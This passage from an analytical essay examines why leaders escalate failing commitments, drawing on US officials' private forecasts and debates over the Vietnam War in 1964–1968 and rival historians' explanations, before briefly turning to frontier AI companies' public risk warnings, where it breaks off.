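The objection is also correct for some leaders, which is consistent with the theory. A leader has good reason to stop early if a disaster would bring much worse punishment than a moderate defeat and the leader will probably still be in office when it happens. Goemans's contrast between types of government is based on the same reasoning.

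### Telling blame from bias

Both accounts predict that people who made the original decision will escalate more than those who inherited it. Staw attributed this to self-justification, but outside the laboratory the greater blame they would face could explain it equally well.

Both also predict more escalation as sunk costs grow. Kanodia and colleagues sketch an extension of their model to projects with many stages. The later managers discover a mistake, the less talented they appear, so switching damages their reputation most when they have already spent the most. An observer might conclude that they continued because of past spending, when they were protecting their future wages.

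The accounts differ in other circumstances:

| Circumstance | If leaders are avoiding blame | If psychological bias is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The failure will probably surface after the leader has left | More escalation | Little difference |
| Outsiders can see the same bad news as the leader | Less escalation | Little difference |
| Stopping carries no personal penalty | Less escalation | Escalation may continue |
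| The leader's reputation is already settled | Less escalation | Little difference |

Laboratory evidence suggests that bias explains at least some escalation, since students escalate in anonymous exercises where they have no job to lose. The war studies provide better evidence of blame avoidance, because the leaders they examine had a great deal to lose. But researchers cannot randomly assign leaders to wars, and a new leader with less to fear from ending a war may also be less emotionally attached to it.

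Evidence about time in office is also hard to interpret. In Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi's (2015) model, fear of losing office discourages democratic leaders from going to war, but only if they can stand for re-election. Leaders in their last permitted term should therefore be more prone to conflict. The model is about starting wars, and term limits could make leaders either more or less willing to end them. A president who cannot run again has less to fear from admitting failure, but can also hand the problem to a successor sooner.

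Private records can help distinguish between these explanations, because a leader avoiding blame may be realistic in private and optimistic only in public. A pessimistic private forecast is evidence against wishful thinking, but it does not rule out every bias, because someone gambling to recover losses may also know that the odds are poor. A leader saying that withdrawal would lose them an election or damage their reputation would be better evidence of blame avoidance.

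Leaders have good reason not to say this publicly. Kanodia and colleagues point out that people protecting their reputations will conceal their mistakes, so documented cases are likely to come mainly from people who were promised anonymity or from evidence that emerged long afterwards, such as the secret recordings and classified memoranda of the 1960s.

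## What did American officials privately expect in Vietnam?

In 1965 most of Johnson's senior advisers believed that the war was going badly, but far fewer believed that the United States would lose no matter what it did. Several officials wrote memoranda saying both that the present policy was failing and that a larger effort had a fair chance.

Most of the evidence comes from Johnson's telephone recordings and two collections of documents. The first is *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a State Department series that includes the main memoranda. The second is the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the war that McNamara commissioned in 1967 and Ellsberg leaked to the press in 1971.

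### Two telephone calls in May 1964

On 27 May 1964, Johnson telephoned Richard Russell, an old friend who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Russell called Vietnam "the damned worst mess I ever saw" and said he did not know what to do about it, according to the transcript in the Presidential Recordings Program's *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 27 May 1964*. Johnson replied that he had felt that way for six months. Russell said that if forced to choose, he would pull out rather than send Americans to fight. He suggested helping to install a government in Saigon that would ask the Americans to leave.

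Johnson thought that leaving Vietnam would make the United States look "mighty bad". His advisers were telling him he had to show some force, but he doubted their assurances that China would stay out. He talked about a sergeant on the White House staff, a father of six, whom he pictured whenever he thought about sending troops. "I just haven't got the nerve to do it," he said, but he saw no other way out.

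About half an hour later, in a call the programme published as *Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964*, Johnson told McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, that he did not think Vietnam was "worth fighting for" and did not think "we can get out". He asked what Vietnam was worth to him. But he said that if you ran from the Communists, "they may just chase you right into your own kitchen".

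The historian Robert Dallek advises some scepticism about the first call. He told American RadioWorks that Johnson sometimes exaggerated his agreement with people to win their confidence or test an idea. But Johnson said much the same thing to Bundy, who was readier than Russell to use force, so a wish to please the listener is unlikely to explain both calls. Johnson seems to have dreaded the war without having decided what to do about it.

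Johnson was publicly reluctant to fight, too. Nine days before the calls, he had asked Congress for an extra $125 million in aid to South Vietnam, and in July he sent about 5,000 more military personnel but no combat units. Campaigning in October, he promised not to send American boys "nine or ten thousand miles away from home" to do what Asian boys ought to do for themselves. He did not tell voters that, three days before he called Russell, his officials had given him a twelve-page set of options for bombing the North.

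### Bundy's case for bombing that might fail

After Johnson won the election, his advisers pressed him to choose a course in Vietnam. On 27 January 1965 Bundy wrote to him that he and McNamara were now "pretty well convinced" that current policy could lead only to a disastrous defeat. Bundy said Johnson could either use military power to force the Communists to change course or negotiate to save what little he could. Bundy and McNamara leaned towards force.

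Bundy then visited Vietnam, and while he was there guerrillas attacked an American base at Pleiku. In the memorandum he delivered to Johnson late on 7 February, he wrote that "without new U.S. action defeat appears inevitable", probably within the next year or so. He saw some grounds for hope, because the South Vietnamese army had done well in January and most people in the South did not want the Viet Cong to win. He recommended "sustained reprisal", meaning continuous bombing of the North that would rise and fall with the level of violence in the South.

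In an annex, which Vassar College has published as *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson*, Bundy put the odds that bombing would change the course of the war "somewhere between 25% and 75%". With a range that wide, he was in effect admitting he did not know. He argued that the policy would be worthwhile even if it failed. It would blunt the accusation that the United States had not done all it could, an accusation that would matter "in many countries, including our own". It would also give others more to lose by starting guerrilla wars elsewhere.

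Bundy recommended a larger effort while accepting that it might well fail. He justified it by the future benefits he expected even from a failed campaign, not by what the country had already spent. One expected benefit, deterring similar wars, was doubtful because he conceded that failure in Vietnam for any reason would gravely weaken America's ability to deter them.

Bundy told Johnson that the struggle would be long even at best, and that the American people should know it. The next day the press secretary, George Reedy, told reporters that Bundy and Johnson had held "no substantive conversations" the night before, although they had met for 37 minutes. Johnson soon approved continuing strikes. In a memorandum of 16 February, Bundy admitted that he had been confusing whether Johnson had firmly decided to keep bombing with whether he should say so publicly. Johnson never gave the speech Bundy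 had drafted for him. The drafts are in a file named "Feb. 1965 Non-Speech on Vietnam", according to an editor's note in the State Department series. The sustained bombing began on 2 March, and the Marines landed six days later.

### Humphrey's warning

Vice President Hubert Humphrey objected in mid-February, mainly on political grounds. He doubted that voters would understand fightingSouth Vietnam's war on terms they had rejected in Korea twelve years earlier, for a government that could not manage its own affairs. He wrote that cutting losses was always hard, but that Johnson had just won a landslide and 1965 was "the year of minimum political risk". He predicted that if the administration instead went "from frustration to escalation", opposition would grow steadily, and would come from liberals, labour and church groups rather than the Republican right.

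This turned out to be a good forecast, but it is weaker evidence of what Johnson believed, because nobody can prove that he read the memorandum. Mark Atwood Lawrence notes in *The Prisoner of Events in Vietnam* that Johnson's aide Bill Moyers later said he had passed it on. Johnson kept Humphrey out of most discussions of Vietnam for about a year afterwards, which suggests that he at least knew what his vice president thought.

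### McNaughton's percentages

John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, was McNamara's closest adviser on the war. On 24 March 1965 he drafted a plan for McNamara, *Proposed Course of Action re: Vietnam*, and gave each American aim a weight. He gave 70% to avoiding a humiliating defeat, which would damage America's reputation as a guarantor. He gave 20% to keeping South Vietnam and its neighbours out of Chinese hands, and 10% to allowing the South Vietnamese "a better, freer way of life".

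McNaughton thought that efforts inside South Vietnam would probably not prevent a collapse. He called the American position a "trilemma" because officials had found reasons to reject all three remedies:

- Heavy bombing of the North might not break Hanoi's will and could bring in China.
- Large numbers of American troops might end up besieged, as the French had been.
- A negotiated exit would probably be humiliating.

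He nonetheless recommended preparing to send more troops, continuing the bombing at a slower pace and opening quiet talks. He warned that with ground troops there were "no obvious circuit-breakers", because once they had arrived the United States could hardly withdraw them without admitting defeat. Even if the United States eventually failed, he wrote, it had to look like a "good doctor" who had kept promises, taken risks and "gotten bloodied". He also listed ways to limit the damage of failure, such as telling the world that South Vietnam had been a uniquely hopeless case, or using the next coup in Saigon as an excuse to leave.

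The percentages were McNaughton's own judgement, in a paper marked "first draft". They also changed quickly. In January, according to Time's *Pentagon Papers*, McNamara had pencilled his approval on a McNaughton paper that gave the real aim as containing China. McNaughton wanted to protect the country's reputation, which doesn't show whether presidents were also protecting their own.

Johnson made the public case in a speech at Johns Hopkins University on 7 April. He said the objective was South Vietnam's independence and "its freedom from attack", and promised that the United States would not be defeated. He also said abandoning South Vietnam would shake other countries' confidence in American promises. The public therefore heard McNaughton's main reason, but not his doubt that the effort would work.

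The public also did not hear about the change in the troops' mission. The day before the speech, Bundy had signed an order recording Johnson's approval of 18,000 to 20,000 more support troops and a more active role for the Marines. Under the order, officials were to avoid "premature publicity". Two weeks later, McNamara, McNaughton and the commanders met in Honolulu. Nearly all of them agreed that air strikes alone would not persuade Hanoi that it could not win, according to *Chapter VI Numbed* (2011), part of an online biography of McNaughton.

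### The debate of July 1965

By June the guerrillas had regained the initiative. In a call on 15 June, Johnson asked Senator Birch Bayh, "They're winning—why would they want to talk?" Three days later Bundy passed on to McNamara the president's wish for "more dramatic and effective action" in the South, according to the chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a*. Yet that same month Johnson also told McNamara that he did not believe the enemy would ever quit.

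Undersecretary of State George Ball made the fullest case against sending more troops. On 1 July, he wrote in *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam* that no one could assure Johnson of beating the Viet Cong "no matter how many hundred thousand" foreign troops he deployed. Ball predicted that American troops would take heavy casualties in a country they were ill-equipped to fight in, and that the government would then be unable to stop short of complete success without national humiliation. He thought humiliation the likelier result, and argued that it was better to accept a smaller embarrassment while the United States could still choose to.

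Johnson's other advisers disagreed with Ball and, to some extent, with each other. The table draws mainly on the account of the July debate in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*.

| Adviser | What he expected | What he recommended |
|---|---|---|
| George Ball | Defeat or stalemate at a higher cost | Cap forces at 72,000, limit their combat role and negotiate |
| William Bundy, assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother | Trouble if the build-up ran ahead of the public or the army's experience | Delay more troops and heavier bombing |
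| John McNaughton | A 50-50 chance of a "win" by 1968, even with 200,000 to 400,000 troops | Bomb the supply routes hard |
| Robert McNamara | A "good chance" of an acceptable outcome within a reasonable time | Increase American and allied combat battalions from 16 to 44 |
| Dean Rusk, secretary of state | Ruin and probably a catastrophic war if America's commitments became unreliable | Do whatever was needed to deny the North victory |

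McNamara gave his hopeful forecast on 20 July, about a week after McNaughton had estimated even odds. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because an "acceptable outcome" is easier to achieve than a win. McNamara also had a reason to sound confident, since he was asking the president for a very large number of men. The Pentagon historian who reviewed his memoranda remarked that, "except in public", he never again made such an optimistic statement about Vietnam while he was defence secretary.

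In the same month, though, McNamara wrote that the Viet Cong were "winning now" and that the chances of a favourable settlement under present conditions were small, in a text published as *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*. He was using the failure of the current effort to argue for a bigger one. Intelligence analysts warned that it was "almost certain" North Vietnam would respond by sending more of its own troops. But according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, officials had by then ruled out both leaving and settling for a stalemate, and this made 44 battalions a more sensible choice than a smaller number.

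Johnson announced his decision at a press conference on 28 July. He said he was raising the force from 75,000 to 125,000, but did not mention the further 50,000 he had privately agreed to. Asked whether the new troops meant relying less on the South Vietnamese, he replied that they did not imply "any change in policy whatever". But McNamara had just recommended giving American troops a new mission, to seek out and destroy the enemy's main units instead of mainly supporting the South Vietnamese army.

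Officials spoke more openly about some of the dangers. In August McNamara told congressional committees that bombing the oil stores at Haiphong, the North's main port, would increase the risk of Chinese intervention. The administration was more willing to discuss the risk of a wider war, which helped it justify restraint, than the chance that its strategy would fail.

### McNamara loses confidence

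McNamara's optimism lasted about four months. After a short visit to Vietnam in late November 1965, he told Johnson there was about an even chance of a military stand-off in early 1967 "at a much higher level of conflict", even with the reinforcements he was recommending, which would bring the force to about 400,000 by the end of 1966. He expected American deaths to reach 1,000 a month, according to RallyPoint's *McNamara warns Johnson that communists are gaining strength in South Vietnam*. As he left Saigon, he had told reporters that "we have stopped losing the war", though he warned that it would be long.

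The administration shared more of its thinking with selected politicians. A memorandum from that December (LBJ Library, 2025) records private briefings for members of the House of Representatives. They heard that the United States had to send more troops to avoid "a military defeat or stalemate", and that operations would require an extra $10 to $12 billion in January.

Johnson stopped bombing the North on 24 December and presented the pause as a search for peace. McNaughton had privately written that the American terms amounted to "capitulation by a Communist force which is far from beaten". Four days into the pause, Rusk told Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, that there was "only the slimmest of chances" that it would change Hanoi's aims. In a cable quoted in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, Rusk explained that the main reasons for extending it were diplomatic and domestic. The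 government had to show Americans that it had tried everything else before it asked for many more men and billions of dollars. Officials also hoped for some diplomatic gain, such as a rift between the Communist powers.

In January 1966 McNaughton described the war as "an escalating military stalemate". North Vietnam was matching the American deployments, so neither side was gaining a decisive advantage. He wrote that the reasons for going in were now largely academic and that the objective was to avoid humiliation. He still supported sending more troops. McNamara borrowed some of his language in a memorandum to Johnson on 24 January, in which he recommended resuming the bombing while promising little from it. In his State of the Union address that month, Johnson said that Americans would stay in Vietnam "until aggression has stopped". The bombing resumed on 31 January.

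In October 1966, when 325,000 American troops were in Vietnam, McNamara returned from another visit and wrote to Johnson that he saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". He estimated that the enemy was losing more than 60,000 men a year but could more than replace them. Bombing had neither significantly reduced the flow of men and supplies nor broken morale in Hanoi. Pacification, the effort to secure the villages and win over their people, had "if anything gone backward". McNamara still wanted to level off at 470,000 troops, build a barrier against infiltration and prepare for a longer war that the public would tolerate.

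The military chiefs rejected almost all of this and asked for heavier bombing. In November, Johnson mostly sided with McNamara, approving a modest increase in troops and keeping the air war at its existing level. Private doubt therefore slowed the escalation, but the force kept growing.

McNamara grew more disillusioned over the following months, as some of his memoranda show in the New York Times' *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study* (1971). In May 1967 he told Johnson that the sight of a superpower killing or seriously injuring 1,000 civilians a week was "not a pretty one". Westmoreland wanted up to 200,000 more troops. McNamara proposed adding no more than 30,000 and confining the bombing to the southern part of North Vietnam. In July, with Johnson and McNamara beside him, Westmoreland told reporters that talk of a stalemate was "complete fiction". Johnson then raised the limit on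 troops to 525,000. He replaced McNamara early the next year, shortly before changing course himself.

### How pessimistic were they?

Some officials were much more hopeful than McNamara. In January 1966, Bundy forwarded a telegram from Lodge and observed that the ambassador was "as optimistic as McNamara is pessimistic" about military success, according to the Office of the Historian's *January 1–31*. Westmoreland and the military chiefs generally thought that more force would work. Johnson was hearing real disagreement, and he could find support for almost any expectation in what he read.

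The pessimists were not always right either. American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) notes how much praise Ball has since received for his dissent. But in a January 1966 memorandum opposing the resumption of bombing, he warned that a sustained campaign would "more than likely" lead to war with China. Russell had been certain that China would send troops to fight the Americans in Vietnam. The United States bombed the North for years without fighting China openly, though Chinese anti-aircraft and engineering troops served there. By 1967, Ball's record on China gave people a reason to discount his other forecasts.

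The memoranda were also written to persuade. An adviser who wanted bombing or more troops had reason to make the current situation look desperate and the proposal look promising, as Bundy did in February 1965 and McNamara did in July. The estimates of 25%, 50-50 and 70% deserve particular caution because they were impressions rather than calculations. The most revealing passages are those that weakened the adviser's own case, such as Bundy's admission that the bombing might fail and McNaughton's warning that troops would be hard to withdraw.

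Memoirs are less reliable than records from the time. McNamara wrote in 1995 that he and his colleagues had been "terribly wrong", but that was easier to say thirty years later, and his doubts reflect better on him than his forecast of July 1965. Ellsberg recalled that on a flight home in October 1966, McNamara insisted the situation was getting worse, then minutes after landing told reporters about great progress on every front. The private remark is consistent with the memorandum McNamara wrote that week, but Ellsberg published his account decades later, as a celebrated opponent of the war. McNaughton died in a plane crash in 1967, so he never revised his views in a memoir, and part of his diary survives.

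The record does not support any "simple, rigid" interpretation of Johnson's attitudes, according to a commentary on the Bundy call in Not Even Past, a University of Texas history magazine. Johnson seems to have held contradictory ideas at once. In *'I Made Mistakes'* (2019), a study of McNamara's Vietnam policy, Aurélie Basha i Novosejt dates his rift with Johnson to 1965. It widened during the year as McNamara lost patience with the White House's inflexibility over negotiations, and he considered leaving. In their 2025 biography, *McNamara at War*, William and Philip Taubman ask why he stayed so long in charge of a war he no longer thought the army could win.

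## Did American presidents escalate to avoid losing on their watch?

Johnson kept approving more force in Vietnam even though he and his advisers doubted it would win the war. In *Papers on the War*, Ellsberg (1972) argued that Johnson and the presidents before him were mainly trying not to lose South Vietnam before the next election. Other participants and historians have attributed the escalation to wishful thinking, sincere fear of communism, Johnson's domestic programme or his pride.

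### Ellsberg's stalemate machine

Ellsberg reduced presidential behaviour in each Vietnam crisis from 1950 to 1968 to three rules:

- Rule 1: Do not lose South Vietnam to the Communists, or appear likely to, before the next election.
- Rule 2: Avoid ten drastic steps, from bombing Laos to using nuclear weapons, unless Rule 1 requires them.
- Rule 3: Make a loss unlikely within the next six months. If milder measures are not enough, take the least drastic of the ten steps that will do it. Then use everything now permitted to improve the chance of eventual victory, and never appear to give up on winning.

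The rules apply when South Vietnam looks close to collapse. Withdrawing would break Rule 1, and escalating enough to make victory likely would break Rule 2 more than the crisis requires. The president therefore takes one or two new steps, usually fewer than his advisers say he needs to win, and the immediate danger passes.

The administration has told the public that the new policy will work. Over the following months, internal government reports also become more optimistic, and the first reactions in Vietnam seem to confirm this optimism. Ellsberg called this phase "euphoria". Officials adopt more ambitious goals and tolerate rising costs, but the president takes no new kind of action. Meanwhile, the Communists increase their effort enough to avoid defeat, as the intelligence agencies had predicted. When South Vietnam weakens again, the president has more troops and promises at stake than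 last time, so he is even less willing to lose.

In this model optimism follows escalation rather than causing it, so hopeful statements made between crises are weak evidence of why a president escalated. The model also resembles the blame model, because a president who holds on until he leaves office passes the loss to somebody else. Kirkus Reviews summarised the argument in 1972, saying that each president escalated "to stay in the game" and made it harder for his successors to get out.

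### The decision of July 1965

The crisis that summer began on 7 June, when Westmoreland asked for troops. The South Vietnamese army was crumbling, and McNamara told his staff they were "in a hell of a mess", according to *The War Bells Have Rung* (Herring, 2015), a study of Johnson's telephone recordings.

Bator (2007), in *No Good Choices*, sorts the advice Johnson received into four options. He could invade North Vietnam. He could approve Westmoreland's plan, with 175,000 troops by Christmas, and ask Congress for a new resolution, a tax increase and authority to call up the reserves. He could stop at 100,000 troops and see how they performed, as William Bundy proposed. Or he could withdraw under cover of a negotiation. Johnson chose a fifth course. He gave Westmoreland most of the troops but asked Congress for none of those measures.

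| Step to avoid under Rule 2 | Position at the end of July 1965 |
|---|---|
| 1. Bomb South Vietnam or Laos | Taken |
| 2. Bomb North Vietnam | Taken |
| 3. Send American combat troops to Vietnam | Taken in March, greatly expanded in July |
| 4. Send combat troops to Laos or Cambodia | Avoided |
| 5. Impose wartime controls at home | Avoided |
| 6. Destroy Hanoi, Haiphong or the dikes, or mine Haiphong harbour | Avoided |
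| 7. Call up the reserves | Considered and rejected |
| 8. Take over South Vietnam's government and military command | Avoided |
| 9. Invade North Vietnam | Considered and rejected |
| 10. Use nuclear weapons | Avoided |

Johnson's private explanations fit Rule 3 well. He described the new troops to McNamara as "more of a holding action" and did not say they would win. He told Mansfield he was trying to get through the monsoon season, which would end in September. He told Russell that calling up the reserves "puts me out there further than I want to get".

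The number of troops fits Rule 3 less well, because the rule calls for the minimum and William Bundy's plan was smaller. On 21 June Johnson had told his aide Bill Moyers that he didn't think he should go over 100,000. Bator says the final figure was the lowest that McNamara could persuade Westmoreland to support in public. If so, Johnson was looking for the minimum that would keep Westmoreland from complaining, which may have been more than he needed to hold South Vietnam.

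Ellsberg also wrote the rules after the events. Johnson approved air strikes in Laos in December 1964, before the bombing of the North and the landing of combat troops. This matches the order of Ellsberg's list, but he could have arranged the list to fit. Almost any medium-sized escalation also obeys the rules, because the president judges what is necessary. The rules do exclude a withdrawal that lets South Vietnam fall before an election and a drastic new step taken while the war is going well. Ellsberg maintained that every significant escalation had come when failure seemed imminent.

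### Schlesinger's quagmire

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked for Kennedy, gave the best-known rival explanation in his book *The Bitter Heritage*. He argued that officials had "reasonably regarded" each step as the last they would need, and so had walked into a quagmire without meaning to. He called the result a "tragedy without villains". Ellsberg thought this explanation was wrong and harmful. In a passage that Time quoted, he said it "underwrites deceits that have served a succession of Presidents".

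Schlesinger answered in "Eyeless in Indochina", an essay in the *New York Review of Books* in October 1971. He accepted that intelligence reports had been mostly pessimistic, but pointed to the endless memoranda reporting progress. He also criticised Leslie Gelb, who had directed the team that wrote the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg's reply was delayed, so the magazine printed Gelb's first, on 2 December.

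Gelb disagreed with both men. He argued against Schlesinger that presidents rarely accepted the largest proposals, even though almost no others came with a promise of victory. In November 1961 Kennedy's advisers told him not to expect much improvement unless he accepted their whole programme, but he accepted only part of it. In 1964 and 1965 the military chiefs promised success in the air war only if they could bomb every target in the first eight weeks, but Johnson released the targets gradually over four years. A president who expected each step to be the last is unlikely to have kept choosing steps that his advisers said were too small. Gelb also distinguished reports of progress from forecasts of success.

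Gelb disagreed with Ellsberg, arguing that there had been plenty of real optimism and that presidents had cared about more than keeping their jobs. He thought they continued the war mainly "to preserve American prestige and to avoid a larger war elsewhere". He pointed out that Ellsberg himself had believed in that cause well into 1967.

Two weeks later Schlesinger apologised for misreading Gelb and agreed that prestige had mattered more than any forecast. But he still thought Kennedy had expected to defeat an insurgency of about 15,000 fighters, a victory that seemed entirely possible for most of 1962. He believed Johnson found it "viscerally inconceivable" that the greatest power in the world could not beat a guerrilla army. Both Gelb and Schlesinger admitted they could well be wrong about whether the presidents had been seeking a military victory.

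The quagmire thesis explains the hopeful mood of 1962 and the small size of the early commitments, but not the decision to escalate in July 1965. That summer Johnson told McNamara that nobody thought 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 troops would end the war. According to Herring, he also told Mansfield that if the generals got 150,000 men, they would need another 150,000, and then another.

### Gelb and Betts: a system that worked

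Gelb and Betts (1979), in *The Irony of Vietnam*, argued that the American political system had worked in the sense that it did what leaders and most voters wanted and kept South Vietnam from falling. Presidents considered the options, listened to dissenters and understood that their chances were poor, but chose a middle course. In a foreword to the 2016 edition, the journalist Fareed Zakaria recalls Henry Kissinger's remark that most memoranda offer a president nuclear war, total capitulation or the author's own sensible proposal. Zakaria writes that Vietnam policy followed the third option for fifteen years.

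Gelb and Ellsberg describe much the same behaviour but explain it differently. Ellsberg argues that presidents found losing unacceptable because it would damage them politically. Gelb and Betts put more weight on conviction. American leaders remembered that concessions had encouraged Hitler, and believed that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbours would follow like dominoes.

Belief in the commitment explains why presidents of both parties kept it up, and why officials who never ran for office recommended the same policies. Johnson also defended the war in private as a matter of American credibility, so often that Herring calls it almost a ritual. He told Senator Birch Bayh that if the United States walked out, forty-four nations would conclude they could not depend on it.

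But many of those nations were less worried than he was. *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* notes that many allied officials doubted the outcome mattered to Western security, and that the US government knew this. Johnson sent Clark Clifford, a lawyer who later became defence secretary, to visit the countries that were supposed to fall next, and they were so little worried that Clifford turned against the war. A government protecting its reputation among its allies had good reason to take their views seriously. McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1996 that the domino theory was "never the real reason for action" at the White House, though he was recalling events from thirty years earlier.

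Conviction also does not easily explain why Johnson disguised the July decision. The system Gelb and Betts describe depends on leaders and voters broadly agreeing, but Johnson avoided the debate in Congress that would have tested whether they agreed.

### Bator: protecting the Great Society

Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy national security adviser, tried to explain why the president disguised the escalation. Bator worked mainly on Europe and economics, and admits he was fond of Johnson. In July 1965 Congress was close to final votes on Medicare, which provided health insurance for the elderly, and on a law protecting Black Americans' right to vote. Both were part of the Great Society, Johnson's large programme of social reform, and many more bills were waiting.

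Bator thinks Johnson saw every honest course as a threat to this programme. Withdrawal would have started a fight over who lost Vietnam, like the one over China that had damaged President Truman. Openly going to war would have let conservatives argue that the country couldn't afford both the war and the reforms. Opponents could block a bill in the Senate if 34 of the 100 senators refused to end debate, and Bator counts 20 from the Deep South and 14 conservative Republicans. Even William Bundy's smaller plan was risky, because the generals might have complained to their friends in Congress. Johnson therefore gave Westmoreland most of what he wanted and played down the escalation.

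Some documents support this. On 17 July McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, reported Johnson's belief that a larger budget request would "kill domestic legislative program". Two days later Bundy gave Johnson a list of five reasons for not asking Congress for the war's full first-year cost. The third was that the request would help the enemies of Johnson's domestic programme. Johnson crossed out that reason and told Bundy to rewrite the list without it. Given Vance's report, it seems more likely that Johnson did not want the reason on paper than that he thought it was wrong. Bator concedes that he has no "smoking guns", and says a president would be careful not to leave any.

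This theory explains the understated troop numbers, the missing tax increase and the delay until late July. Johnson gave Russell and Mansfield another reason for keeping the decision quiet: he wanted to avoid alarming China and the Soviet Union, and Rusk did urge caution on those grounds. Bator replies that both governments could see what was happening anyway and that a calm televised explanation would not have provoked them.

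Bator's case is weaker on why Johnson fought at all. He doubts that Johnson would have left Vietnam even without the Great Society. He thinks Johnson would have asked openly for support, or might just possibly have settled for 100,000 troops. The theory is also harder to apply to 1966 and 1967, because by then much of the programme was already law and the war was threatening the rest. In 1967 Congress refused to raise taxes for the war unless Johnson accepted steep cuts in social spending.

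### Logevall: room to withdraw

The historian Fredrik Logevall, in *Choosing War*, argues that Johnson could have avoided the war, and that this was apparent at the time. His article *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* describes how much political room Johnson had. In early 1965 large majorities of the public supported negotiations and wanted to keep American involvement at its existing level. Major newspapers were sceptical, as were Russell, Mansfield and William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Logevall thinks a clear majority of Senate Democrats and moderate Republicans either opposed sending Americans to fight or were ambivalent. Saigon's repeated coups also gave Johnson an excuse to leave.

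Logevall concludes that Johnson escalated because it was easiest in the short term and because he dreaded personal humiliation. In an interview for Responsible Statecraft's *Lacing up LBJ's shoes, Trump is walking willingly into a trap*, Logevall says that if Vietnam was a trap, it was one "you willingly enter". He also speaks of "credibility cubed", meaning the country's credibility abroad, the president's credibility in domestic politics, and the president's personal credibility.

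This explains why Johnson showed so little interest in ways out and kept Humphrey out of discussions of the war after Humphrey's warning. It also fits the way Johnson repeatedly compared withdrawal to running home with his tail between his legs. Herring concludes that his refusal to leave came "as much from his gut as from his mind".

It is hard to know what would have happened if Johnson had withdrawn. Bator objects to Logevall's use of words like "undoubtedly" for events that never took place. He notes that the index of Logevall's 529-page book lists only two pages on the Great Society and none on Medicare or voting rights. He adds that respected supporters had not been able to protect Truman. Bundy's testimony supports both sides. He told Logevall that Johnson could have cut his losses without destroying the Great Society, but he wrote in a 1995 note that Johnson had his "whole legislative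 program" to fear for.

Even if Logevall is right that Johnson had the political room to avoid escalating, Johnson may not have realised it. Herring found no evidence in the recordings that he did. Only Johnson's beliefs about how much room he had can explain his decision, though whether those beliefs were correct matters for judging it.

### Fear of blame or fear for the country?

In all of these explanations except Schlesinger's original quagmire thesis, Johnson was determined not to lose. They differ on what he thought a loss would damage. His motives are hard to separate because he expected his own standing, his party and the country to suffer together. He told Lodge that he would not be "the president who saw Southeast Asia go the way that China went", according to *LBJ, the Great Society, and Vietnam* (2024). He later wrote that defeat would have started a debate that would "shatter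 my presidency, kill my administration, and damage our democracy".

Johnson's statements at the time are uncertain evidence of his motives, because he chose his arguments to suit the listener. He talked to Bayh about treaties and to Martin Luther King about the domino theory, but told Russell that voters would forgive anything except weakness. Decisions are better evidence, especially when protecting himself and protecting the country required different choices.

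One such choice was whether to act on Russell's idea of getting Saigon to ask the Americans to leave. The United States could hardly be accused of abandoning an ally that had sent it away, but Johnson's opponents at home might still have blamed him. He never seriously pursued the idea, which suggests that he feared the blame. The historian Michael Beschloss concludes instead that Johnson took his treaty commitment seriously. Bator doubts that the choice shows either motive, since the CIA could not control Saigon's politics precisely enough to arrange such a request, and any attempt would have exposed Johnson to accusations of helping Hanoi.

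Johnson's decision to disguise the escalation is more revealing, because he accepted serious harm to the war effort largely to protect his position in Congress. The disguise left him without the public backing he would need if the war went badly. Bator argues that it also kept him from challenging Westmoreland's strategy, because he could not start an argument about how to fight a war he was trying to hide. This is good evidence that domestic politics shaped how Johnson fought the war, but not that it was his reason for fighting.

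The 1964 election also affected the timing of the escalation, in this case by delaying it. Officials hoped to put off any escalation until after the election, and they began secret discussions of what to do next on election day. A story about Kennedy would be stronger evidence for Rule 1, if true. His aide Kenneth O'Donnell said Kennedy had told Mansfield that he wanted to leave Vietnam but would have to wait until after the election. However, O'Donnell was a loyal friend, and he published the story once the war had become unpopular.

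Two other facts suggest that re-election was not the only motive. Rusk and McNaughton recommended more troops even though they were not running for office, but they did have reputations to protect and worked for a president who disliked talk of withdrawal. Johnson also kept the force near its peak size for the rest of 1968, after deciding not to seek another term.

### Johnson's safe majority

In November 1964 Johnson won 61% of the vote, and his party took 295 of the 435 House seats and 68 of the 100 Senate seats. If he was mainly worried about the next election, this was the time to withdraw from Vietnam, as Humphrey told him. Under the blame model, a leader with more than three years left in office should also withdraw. In July 1965 the head of the Marine Corps told Johnson that victory would take five years and 500,000 troops. On that estimate, he would be running for re-election in 1968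 during a large and unfinished war.

But Johnson did not feel safe. *LBJ, the Great Society, and Vietnam* argues that he had never forgotten 1952, when the Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress after years of accusing the Democrats of losing China. He also expected his party to lose seats in the 1966 congressional elections, as the president's party usually did. The Republicans gained 47 House seats that year after accusing him of using too little force in Vietnam. *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* disputes the lesson he drew from 1952, arguing that the long war in Korea probably hurt the Democrats more than the loss of China.

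The landslide is therefore strong evidence against the narrowest version of Ellsberg's theory, in which Johnson escalated in 1965 to win in 1968. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that he feared an immediate loss of authority. In January 1965, according to Wilbur Cohen, an official who was there, Johnson told his administration's liaison officers to Congress that he would lose some of his influence every day he was in office, and that something like the Vietnam War might take the rest. He wanted to use his majority quickly to pass his reforms and did not want to use it up defending a defeat.

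## What do frontier AI leaders say about the risk, and what do they do?

Johnson kept his doubts about Vietnam private, but AI leaders publish theirs on their websites. In 2026 the head of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI both wrote that the industry could not safely keep up its pace, and both companies kept building stronger models.

### Warnings before 2026

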